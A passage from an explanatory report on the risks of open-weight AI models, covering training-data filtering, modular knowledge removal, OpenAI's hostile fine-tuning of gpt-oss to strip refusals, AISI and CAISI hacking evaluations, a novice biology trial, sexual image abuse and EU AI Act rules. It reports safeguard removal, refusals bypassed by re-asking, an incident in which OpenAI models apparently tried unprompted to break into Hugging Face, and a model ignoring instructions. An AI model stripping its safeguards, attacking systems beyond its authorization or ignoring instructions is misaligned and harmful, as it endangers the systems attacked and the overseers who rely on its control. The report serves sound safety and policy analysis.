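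Other experiments with filtering have had weaker results. Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from an experimental model's training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that this cut the model's accuracy above random guessing by a third on a test of harmful knowledge. OpenAI filtered dangerous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After OpenAI removed the refusals from both models, they performed about equally well on biology.

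OpenAI's result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset is much milder than removing it, but it does suggest that a large model can learn a subject from the data that remains. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether bigger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were far smaller than the ones that worry regulators.

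The method also seems to suit some dangers better than others. It works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but has done little to stop models producing toxic text or attempting to comply with harmful requests. Cybersecurity is particularly difficult because fixing a flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable module

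Filtering also takes knowledge away from legitimate users. A vaccine laboratory needs a model that understands viruses, and training a second frontier model for such customers would be extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to get several versions of a model from one training run. The technology company AE Studio developed the method, called GRAM, with Anthropic.

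GRAM adds small groups of artificial neurons, called modules, to every layer of a model, with one module for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology text, it uses its general knowledge to predict the next word, but the resulting adjustments go mainly to the virology module. Knowledge of viruses therefore collects there instead of spreading through the whole model. Deleting the module after training removes most of that knowledge.

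Closed developers could switch modules on for approved customers. For an open release, a developer could publish the weights without the sensitive modules and keep the complete model on its own servers. Anyone could then run and adapt the public model, and a vetted laboratory could still get help with virology from the complete one. Both approaches would depend on the developer keeping the modules secret, because after a single leak they could not be recalled, just like published weights.

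Roland and colleagues first tried the method on children's stories sorted by topic, where a model with a topic's module removed performed almost the same as one that had never read about that topic. They then trained models with 800 million weights on general text and on specialised material in virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an area of computer code. Removing a module worked nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and left the model about as good at everything else. After hostile fine-tuning, the model without the module stayed weak in the removed subject, while a model treated with an unlearning method regained almost all of its ability.

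Unlike filtering, GRAM could produce 16 versions of a model from a single training run with four modules. It also isolated the sensitive subjects better than filtering did when half the training text had no labels. This is promising, because no developer can accurately label trillions of words.

They repeated the experiment at seven sizes, up to 5 billion weights. They measured the protection by the fraction of the full model's training needed to match the reduced model's performance on the removed subject, and by this relative measure larger models lost more. But in absolute terms, a large model without its virology module still did better on virology than a small one, so the method does not guarantee that a very large model will fall below any particular level of danger.

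Kimi K3 has more than 500 times as many weights as the largest model in the GRAM experiments. Those experiments measured how well models predict text and did not include practical tasks. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. Nobody has worked out how to turn a GRAM model into a chatbot that follows instructions, and some dangerous abilities may be too closely connected with general knowledge to separate.

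### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that cannot make its safeguards permanent can at least test what its model could do without them. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI did this by training a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Most developers of open-weight models had previously reported only how often the released model refused harmful requests.

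Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best internal training methods on the larger gpt-oss model. One version almost never refused a request and did as well as the original on general tests. They trained a second version on biology with access to a web browser, and a third on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in student competitions.

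The comparison used OpenAI's o3 to show what a stronger closed model could do, and DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 to show what people could already download. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals.

The training improved gpt-oss considerably in biology, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It scored slightly above o3 on one of OpenAI's internal tests and below it on the others. It generally beat the other open-weight models, often by a small margin. SecureBio, a non-profit that OpenAI asked to run further tests, found that the altered model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

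The cybersecurity training made little difference. The altered model still performed worse than o3, and neither could break into the simulated networks without hints. Models have improved greatly at such work since August 2025, so this result is a poor guide to what a current open-weight model could do.

Under OpenAI's rules for severe risks, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice trying to create a known threat. OpenAI had already placed o3 below that level. Since the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall, and only slightly ahead of models that anyone could already download, OpenAI judged the additional risk to be small. The test contributed to its decision to publish.

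OpenAI didn't give the competing open-weight models the same hostile training, so it probably overstated the lead of gpt-oss and therefore the added risk. Other weaknesses would lead it to understate the risk. The training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and future attackers may have better methods than OpenAI had in 2025. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a developer can't rely on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases, each acceptable because it is only a little more dangerous than the last, can still end at an unacceptable level of risk.

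Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI tested gpt-oss against a changing standard, under its own rules and without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning before release.

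Other developers could easily copy the test's explicit description of the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, complains that developers often leave this vague, which makes their results hard to compare. He wants them to specify an attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing starts. He also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

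### What a determined, well-funded user can still do

No published method has been shown to stop the attacker in OpenAI's test. Refusals would delay such a person for minutes, and specialised resistance training perhaps a little longer. Filtering holds up best, but a million-dollar budget would pay for a dataset like the one in *Deep Ignorance* several times over. The attacker could also supply the model with documents. Filtering is more useful against people without money or expert colleagues, who would also get the most new help from an unfiltered model.

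Modular training might work as well as filtering at lower cost, but so far only its inventors have reported results, and only on small models. Developers could combine either method with circuit breaking and optional filters, so that an attacker has to defeat several defences. That would make misuse harder, but developers still could not notice a suspicious user and cut off access, as Anthropic can.

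A developer can keep some control by delaying full publication. In 2026, Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety checks. DeepSeek has also begun to separate what it publishes from what it restricts. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, recommend staged release for models whose risks are tolerable only with extra protection. Staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but its protection ends once the weights are published.

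A developer could also keep part of a model on its own servers permanently. Users would run most of the layers themselves and send partial results to the developer, which would run the rest. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, especially if it is small. Alternatively, the developer could encrypt the weights so that they run only with its cooperation, but this is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and the larger gpt-oss model has over a thousand times as many. With either method, the model would no longer be open-weight.

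Researchers are developing ways to trace copies of models that are already public. They can hide an identifying mark in the weights, or compare two models to see whether one was derived from the other. This could help investigators work out which model a criminal used, but a skilled person can remove the marks. Websites that distribute models already struggle to find versions that break their rules, and licence restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads an altered copy.

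Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems. Developers don't know whether a model can work out dangerous facts from harmless text that a filter lets through, or how to filter reliably in hundreds of languages. They have no standard test of resistance to tampering, and no affordable way to test the thousands of altered models already in circulation. They also have no proven defence against an attacker who gives a fine-tuned model the documents it lacks. Solving these problems would protect only future releases.

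## How much danger does an open release add?

A determined person can remove the safeguards from a published model, so its developer has to assume that somebody will. This matters only if the model can then help people do something they couldn't already do. A model that could coach a beginner through producing anthrax would add a great deal of danger, while one that only lists the symptoms would add none, because an encyclopaedia lists them too. A release's marginal risk is the danger it adds to what already exists, and supporters and critics of open models disagree mostly about its size.

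### Estimating marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) divides the estimate of added danger into six steps and works through two cases. Several of its 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, but a critic of openness can use the same steps.

| Step | Searching for software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
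|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and celebrities |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have free tools for this | People have long used Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 such images by 2020 |
| Existing defences | Companies run similar tools, fix what they find and pay outsiders who report flaws | Websites take images down, and a non-profit coordinates the removals |
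| Added risk | No known case of a malicious user succeeding with an open model | Users can fine-tune a model on one person's photographs, and there are many documented victims |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use AI too, and they have better access to their own systems | The models run on a phone or laptop, so only the images and specially adapted models are worth pursuing |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better tools than attackers and invest in using them | Models already in circulation will stay there |

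Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in cybersecurity but considerable risk in the creation of non-consensual intimate imagery. The cybersecurity conclusion dates from February 2024, when models were much worse at hacking, so it needs checking against newer tests.

They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found gaps in six of them. For example, a study might show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses but not check whether the same information is on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that these studies could not establish an added risk on their own, but did not say the studies were wrong. They also thought researchers had been talking past each other, because each group had examined different steps and made different assumptions.

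The method has acknowledged limits. It doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its dangers, or count what is lost by keeping a useful model private. It also can't account for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

The estimate depends heavily on whether an open release is compared with the world as it is or with a closed release of the same model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed version would be safe, since users also get around the safeguards of hosted models. But a developer could make almost any release look harmless by comparing it with the most capable system in existence, even if hardly anyone has unrestricted access to that system.

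### Small increases that accumulate

OpenAI's researchers worried when they tested gpt-oss that small increases in risk could add up over successive releases, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same concern. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten developers release models one after another and each release raises the existing risk by 10%. The total risk would then be about 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰), even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model had increased the risk only slightly.

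This happens because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. An assessor could avoid the problem by keeping the baseline fixed. With the world before the first release as the baseline, the tenth developer's model would bring the total increase to about 160%. But a fixed baseline holds the last developer responsible for the nine before it, which that developer will consider unfair.

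Better defences can offset some of the increase. If, in the same example, defenders reduced the risk by 10% after every release, the risk would end up about a tenth lower than it began. The objection is therefore strongest where defences improve slowly, so Kapoor and colleagues' fifth step, the ease of defence, needs an estimate of how long defences would take as well as whether they are feasible.

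Tse and colleagues also point out that a comparison on the day of release can't settle how much harm will follow, because people go on to modify the model. Their example is DeepSeek's R1, whose better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get past its safeguards. They want developers to decide in advance what will trigger retesting, and they recommend the most thorough testing, with an outside audit, for any open model that overtakes the closed ones. They note that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

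### How far open models trail in hacking

The best measurements of added risk concern cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, and in July 2026 it published its first public estimate of the gap between open and closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

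AISI began with 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking encryption. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could usually solve 18 of them. Another 25 suit people with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

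GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Each open model still matched the same closed models when AISI repeated the comparison on a larger set of 96 tasks with 20 times as many tokens.

The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to plan and carry out the rest alone. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model when it came out.

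AISI used these results to estimate the lag at four to seven months. It had found a lag of six to ten months in its unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so actual costs may differ. Low prices matter to an attacker who can keep trying after failures. One Claude run costs as much as about 70 runs of V4-Pro, although V4-Pro is less capable at hacking.

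Safeguards hardly affected the tests. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly when it had to work out how a program functions without its source code, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It considers the network attack weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The study did not cover other dangers, such as biological weapons. AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat the sudden improvement that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April.

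How much a lag in months matters depends on how fast the leading models are improving. AISI measures this by the length of the tasks a model can reliably complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI estimated in February that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model with a lead of four to seven months can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long, compared with 2.4 to 4.4 times for a lead of six to ten months. So the gap had narrowed by this measure too, unless the pace has since increased. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend.

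American tests agree fairly well with AISI's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts it level in general ability with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI had placed V4-Pro about eight months behind the US frontier overall. These figures all measure the gap between the best open and closed models, but each open model also differs from earlier open ones.

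### Kimi K3 and later tests

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the model's weights. They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can, up to one that lets the attacker run any code on the target.

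| Result | Leading closed US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Flaws that let the model run any code (of 41) | 20 on average | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done the same, and the best two succeeded six and seven times out of ten. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

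K3 added more risk from people who lack access to an unrestricted closed model, probably including most ordinary criminals, than from people who have it. The usual reading is that K3 added little risk because closed models could already do more. However, the testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, and the public gets those models with the filters on. A criminal who cannot get around the filters has to compare K3 with other models he can use freely, and K3 was a clear advance on GLM-5.2.

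The same filters might explain why K3 was much weaker at hacking than its general ability would predict. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters would have kept advanced hacking out of any answers Moonshot collected, so K3 could not have learned it from them. This explanation is a guess based on a disputed allegation. If it is right, safeguards on closed models also limit what open models learn from them.

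Private firms have since tested newer open models. In October the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the company's best result for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which would inconvenience attackers and endanger companies using it for defence.

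In November the evaluation company Vals compared a DeepSeek model with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved customers. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, the OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives in two simulated break-ins and DeepSeek's met 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the models had to break into one company to reach another. There, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI.

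Open models did even better in a test by an Israeli firm called A Security, which planted 14 flaws in each of several specially made web applications. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five closed models, and GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once over three runs. But each model worked through a list of leads inside A Security's own system, so the test covered only short, well-defined jobs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the test included none from Anthropic. The quoted costs, from $0.81 per flaw for DeepSeek to $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol, left out part of the work.

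Closed models could meanwhile take over harder targets. On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a hardened network called Zero Energy in every run they completed. The network had no deliberate weaknesses, and the models had to devise new techniques. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The faster Astra model typically needed 15 hours and $168 to take over the network.

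Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists caveats to the test. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The network was also smaller than a real company's.

Even so, if open models stayed four to seven months behind, one capable of a similar result would be available to download by about the middle of 2027, and companies would have until then to prepare. The November tests suggest that open models with similar abilities at short, routine hacking jobs are already available.

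### What novices could do in a laboratory

The danger in biology is harder to test, because a model's answers are only part of what an attacker would need. Models do very well in written tests, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that they now outperform people with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work and writing protocols. The largest experiment with beginners working in a laboratory had a different result.

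Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, the participants tried to complete tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main ones were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The participants had to work out the method without being taught and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

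The AI group used the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous biology questions. Four of its members (5.2%) completed all three main tasks, compared with five (6.6%) of the others, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

Other results slightly favoured the AI group. In that group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also grew them about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

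The models were worst at choosing DNA fragments and chemicals, and often suggested the wrong ones. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model, probably because beginners learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping.

The trial was too small for the main result to be reassuring. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers of the tested models, was one of two funders, though it had no authority over the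 design.

The trial's age is the more serious limitation. It ended in August 2025 and used models from mid-2025, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, has the general ability of a closed model from December 2025, so it is probably stronger overall than most of the models the participants used. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The trial suggests that open models similar in ability to those of mid-2025 add modest risk when beginners use them, but it provides little evidence about experts or current models.

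Nobody has documented a biological attack that relied on an open model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against taking the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. The warning is fair because biological attacks were very rare before AI, so a few years without one would be normal even if open models had increased the risk.

### Sexual images of adults and children

One kind of harm from open models has already occurred. After the release of Stable Diffusion in 2022, people began fine-tuning open image generators on small sets of photographs to make sexual pictures of particular people. Kapoor and colleagues regard this as the clearest case of added risk. Earlier editing software could produce such pictures, but using it took skill. Once someone shares an adapted model, a person without that skill can use it, and no company sees the request.

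The same technique works on pictures of children. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images and gets them removed, examined a dark web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 and judged that nearly 3,000 broke British law. The charity also reported that offenders could legally download everything they needed and make images offline, without any chance of detection. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received about 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 the year before. Those reports cover both open and closed tools, so they don't show how much of the increase is due to open models.

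Part of the problem was in the training data. In December 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University reported more than 1,000 known abuse images in LAION-5B, a huge collection of links to pictures that developers had used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. He could check the collection because it was public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that generators trained on nude pictures are vulnerable to this kind of misuse, and that filtering the training data is an effective remedy.

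Closed tools can do similar damage if their owners allow it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's hosted chatbot Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, and that some 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The company restricted the feature after a public outcry, but nobody can do the same to the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's computers.

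Kapoor and colleagues think it is too late to stop the spread of image generators themselves. They would have websites remove models adapted for abuse and social media platforms remove abusive images, though neither measure reaches encrypted or anonymous channels. A new open image generator may now add little risk because the old ones are good enough for abusers. But that is only because earlier developers published models without adequate safeguards, so the risk of image abuse accumulated from one release to the next.

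### Do open models help defenders?

The companies behind the July 2026 letter on open weights argue that openness helps defenders against cyberattacks. An incident that month supports their argument. OpenAI models tried, without human direction, to hack into Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fought off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) identifies the defending model as GLM-5.2 and the intruder as GPT-5.6 Sol.

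Refusals by closed models are probably one reason for the choice. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Someone investigating a break-in has to show the model malicious code and ask how it works, and a filter can't easily distinguish this from an attacker's request. GLM-5.2 refuses less often. In CAISI's tests, it refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack. A company that runs its own copy also keeps the evidence on its own servers.

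The incident shows that an open model can help a defender in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that openness favours defenders overall, because an attacker could have used GLM-5.2 in the same way. It also counts against the idea that keeping a model closed makes it safe, since the intruder was a closed model whose owner had every means of monitoring it.

Closed developers have tried to solve the problem of refusals by vetting customers. On 10 August OpenAI gave approved defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions, days after delaying its stronger Astra model because of that model's hacking abilities. Anthropic had gone further in April, giving 13 large American companies early use of Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. According to a study summary quoted by Mediafax, the 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than they otherwise would have, or roughly 36 extra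 per company per month, based on a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic does not serve. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40%.

Anthropic chose the 13 companies, so they may have been improving anyway, and the study counted the flaws they disclosed, not the ones they fixed. Still, it suggests that restricted access can give defenders a head start. The benefit goes to companies a developer has picked. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software would probably wait much longer for approval, but can download an open model today.

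Kapoor and colleagues point to another advantage for defenders, who can see their own code and activity logs when attackers usually can't. But attackers need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Which advantage matters more depends on how quickly people install fixes. A company that updates its systems every day may benefit from cheap open models that find flaws. A company whose old equipment no longer gets updates gains nothing from knowing about the flaws, but its attackers do.

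### Amodei's argument about biology

In his reply to the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that open weights widen access, strengthen some competition and give customers more control. He rejected the claim that wide access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In his main example, biology, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while protecting people against it would take years. He considered Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use, a best case.

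The second half of this argument is well supported. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested in trials, manufactured and delivered through clinics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

The first half is less certain, and Amodei presented it as a worry. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had good models, a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks, and almost all failed. An attacker would also have to get the materials. Companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check their customers, and health authorities can watch for unusual outbreaks and stockpile medicines. These measures apply whether or not the attacker's model is open. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*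 finds little evidence of how well they would work against AI-assisted attacks, and their benefits are spread so widely that nobody has a strong reason to pay for them.

Someone can consistently welcome an open model that is good at finding software flaws and oppose one that is equally good at virology. A mistake with the software model can often be repaired, and defenders can use the same model to do it. The virology model might help design a vaccine, but it could not do much to speed up making and delivering it.

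Amodei wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says that testing should determine whether open models add risk. His company, Anthropic, could gain from rules that discouraged open releases, but he would exempt less capable models. He also concedes that testing would have to be global, including China, to work. The tests would need to cover the physical work as well as the models' answers. Repeating the novice trial with current models, more participants and no refusals would directly test his claim about speed.

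## How does the European Union regulate open models?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, resembles Amodei's proposal. It requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for large-scale dangers, whether or not they publish the weights. Developers of less powerful open models are exempt from some of the paperwork required of closed developers. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, applies the rules for models through its AI Office and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

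### What the Act waives

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A system is a finished product, such as a customer-service chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies build it into many systems.

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence unless they are high-risk, prohibited by Article 5, or covered by Article 50, which deals with chatbots and AI-generated content. Those three categories contain most of the Act's rules for systems, and Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls the exception "surprisingly limited".

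Article 53 is the main provision for models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53(2) waives the two documentation duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. Article 54(6) also exempts developers of such models from appointing an EU representative if they are based outside the EU.

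Providers of open models must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of their training data, because a free licence reveals little about that data. The policy must include a way to identify when website owners and authors have refused to let others mine their work, and to respect those refusals.

Many small models fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally classify a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. By that measure, Covenant-72B is large enough to qualify, but the volunteer-trained INTELLECT-1 is too small. When many parties build a model together, the Commission usually holds the coordinator responsible, so Covenant AI would probably be responsible for its model rather than the strangers who lent it processors.

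### Why the waivers end above 10²⁵ FLOP

The waivers do not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The Act uses this term for risks that come with the capabilities of the most advanced models and could harm public health, security or fundamental rights on a large scale. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

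Publishing a model's weights and architecture gives outsiders some of the information that the documentation would have contained, which is a reason to drop the documentation requirement. Publication does not make the model less dangerous, so it cannot replace safety testing.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training ends. The developer must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. It does not need permission to release the model. In practice, the duty to prevent theft matters only until an open model is released, because anyone can then download the weights.

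A developer can contest the classification by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The burden of proof is on the developer, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer cannot argue that its safeguards have eliminated the risk. This rule is sensible for open models because other people can remove the safeguards.

But the standard rises as the most advanced models improve, because the Commission compares a model with those available at the time of notification. The provider of an open model that trails them by four to seven months, the gap AISI estimated for hacking, might therefore be able to argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk. Marginal-risk estimates that use the best closed models as their baseline have the same problem. The Commission would also consider how far the open model's compute exceeds the threshold, and it could still designate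 the model on its own initiative.

Distillation leaves another gap. Developers must count the compute they spend generating private training data with a teacher model, but not the compute that trained the teacher. A distilled model can therefore stay below 10²⁵ FLOP even if it learned from a far larger one.

### Which licences and business models qualify

The Commission bases its enforcement on its guidelines, though they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the guidelines, a model qualifies for the waivers only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The licence may require users to credit the developer or to share their own versions on the same terms. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, requires an extra licence above a certain number of users,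 or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

The MIT licence of GLM 5.2 and the Apache licence of gpt-oss meet the EU's conditions for open-source models. Llama's licence does not, because it limits monthly users, and neither does Kimi K3's, because large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

The EU's test for open-source models is looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition. It does not require the training code or a detailed account of the data, so a model like gpt-oss can count as open source under EU rules but not under the Initiative's definition. The Commission also accepts licence terms that forbid dangerous uses, provided they are proportionate and do not single out particular groups, so BLOOM's ban on certain harmful uses might pass. Developers may also verify users' identities before they download a model, as long as they do not discriminate,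 for example by country of origin.

The waivers also depend on how the developer makes money. A developer loses them if it gives the model to academics but charges businesses, requires users to buy support, or offers the model only on its own website in return for fees or advertising. Requiring personal data also counts as payment, unless the data serve only to keep the model secure. The developer may still sell optional extras, such as premium versions and support. It can presumably sell hosted access as well, if customers remain free to download the model and run it elsewhere.

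### When a company that changes a model becomes responsible

Anyone can fine-tune an open model, so the Commission had to decide when a person who changes a model takes over the duties of its "provider", the Act's term for whoever is responsible for it. In principle, they do so when the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

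If a company cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below this limit.

Three hypothetical cases show how the rules fit together. Every model in them reached the EU market after August 2025, and training compute is calculated using the common estimate of six operations per weight per token of training text.

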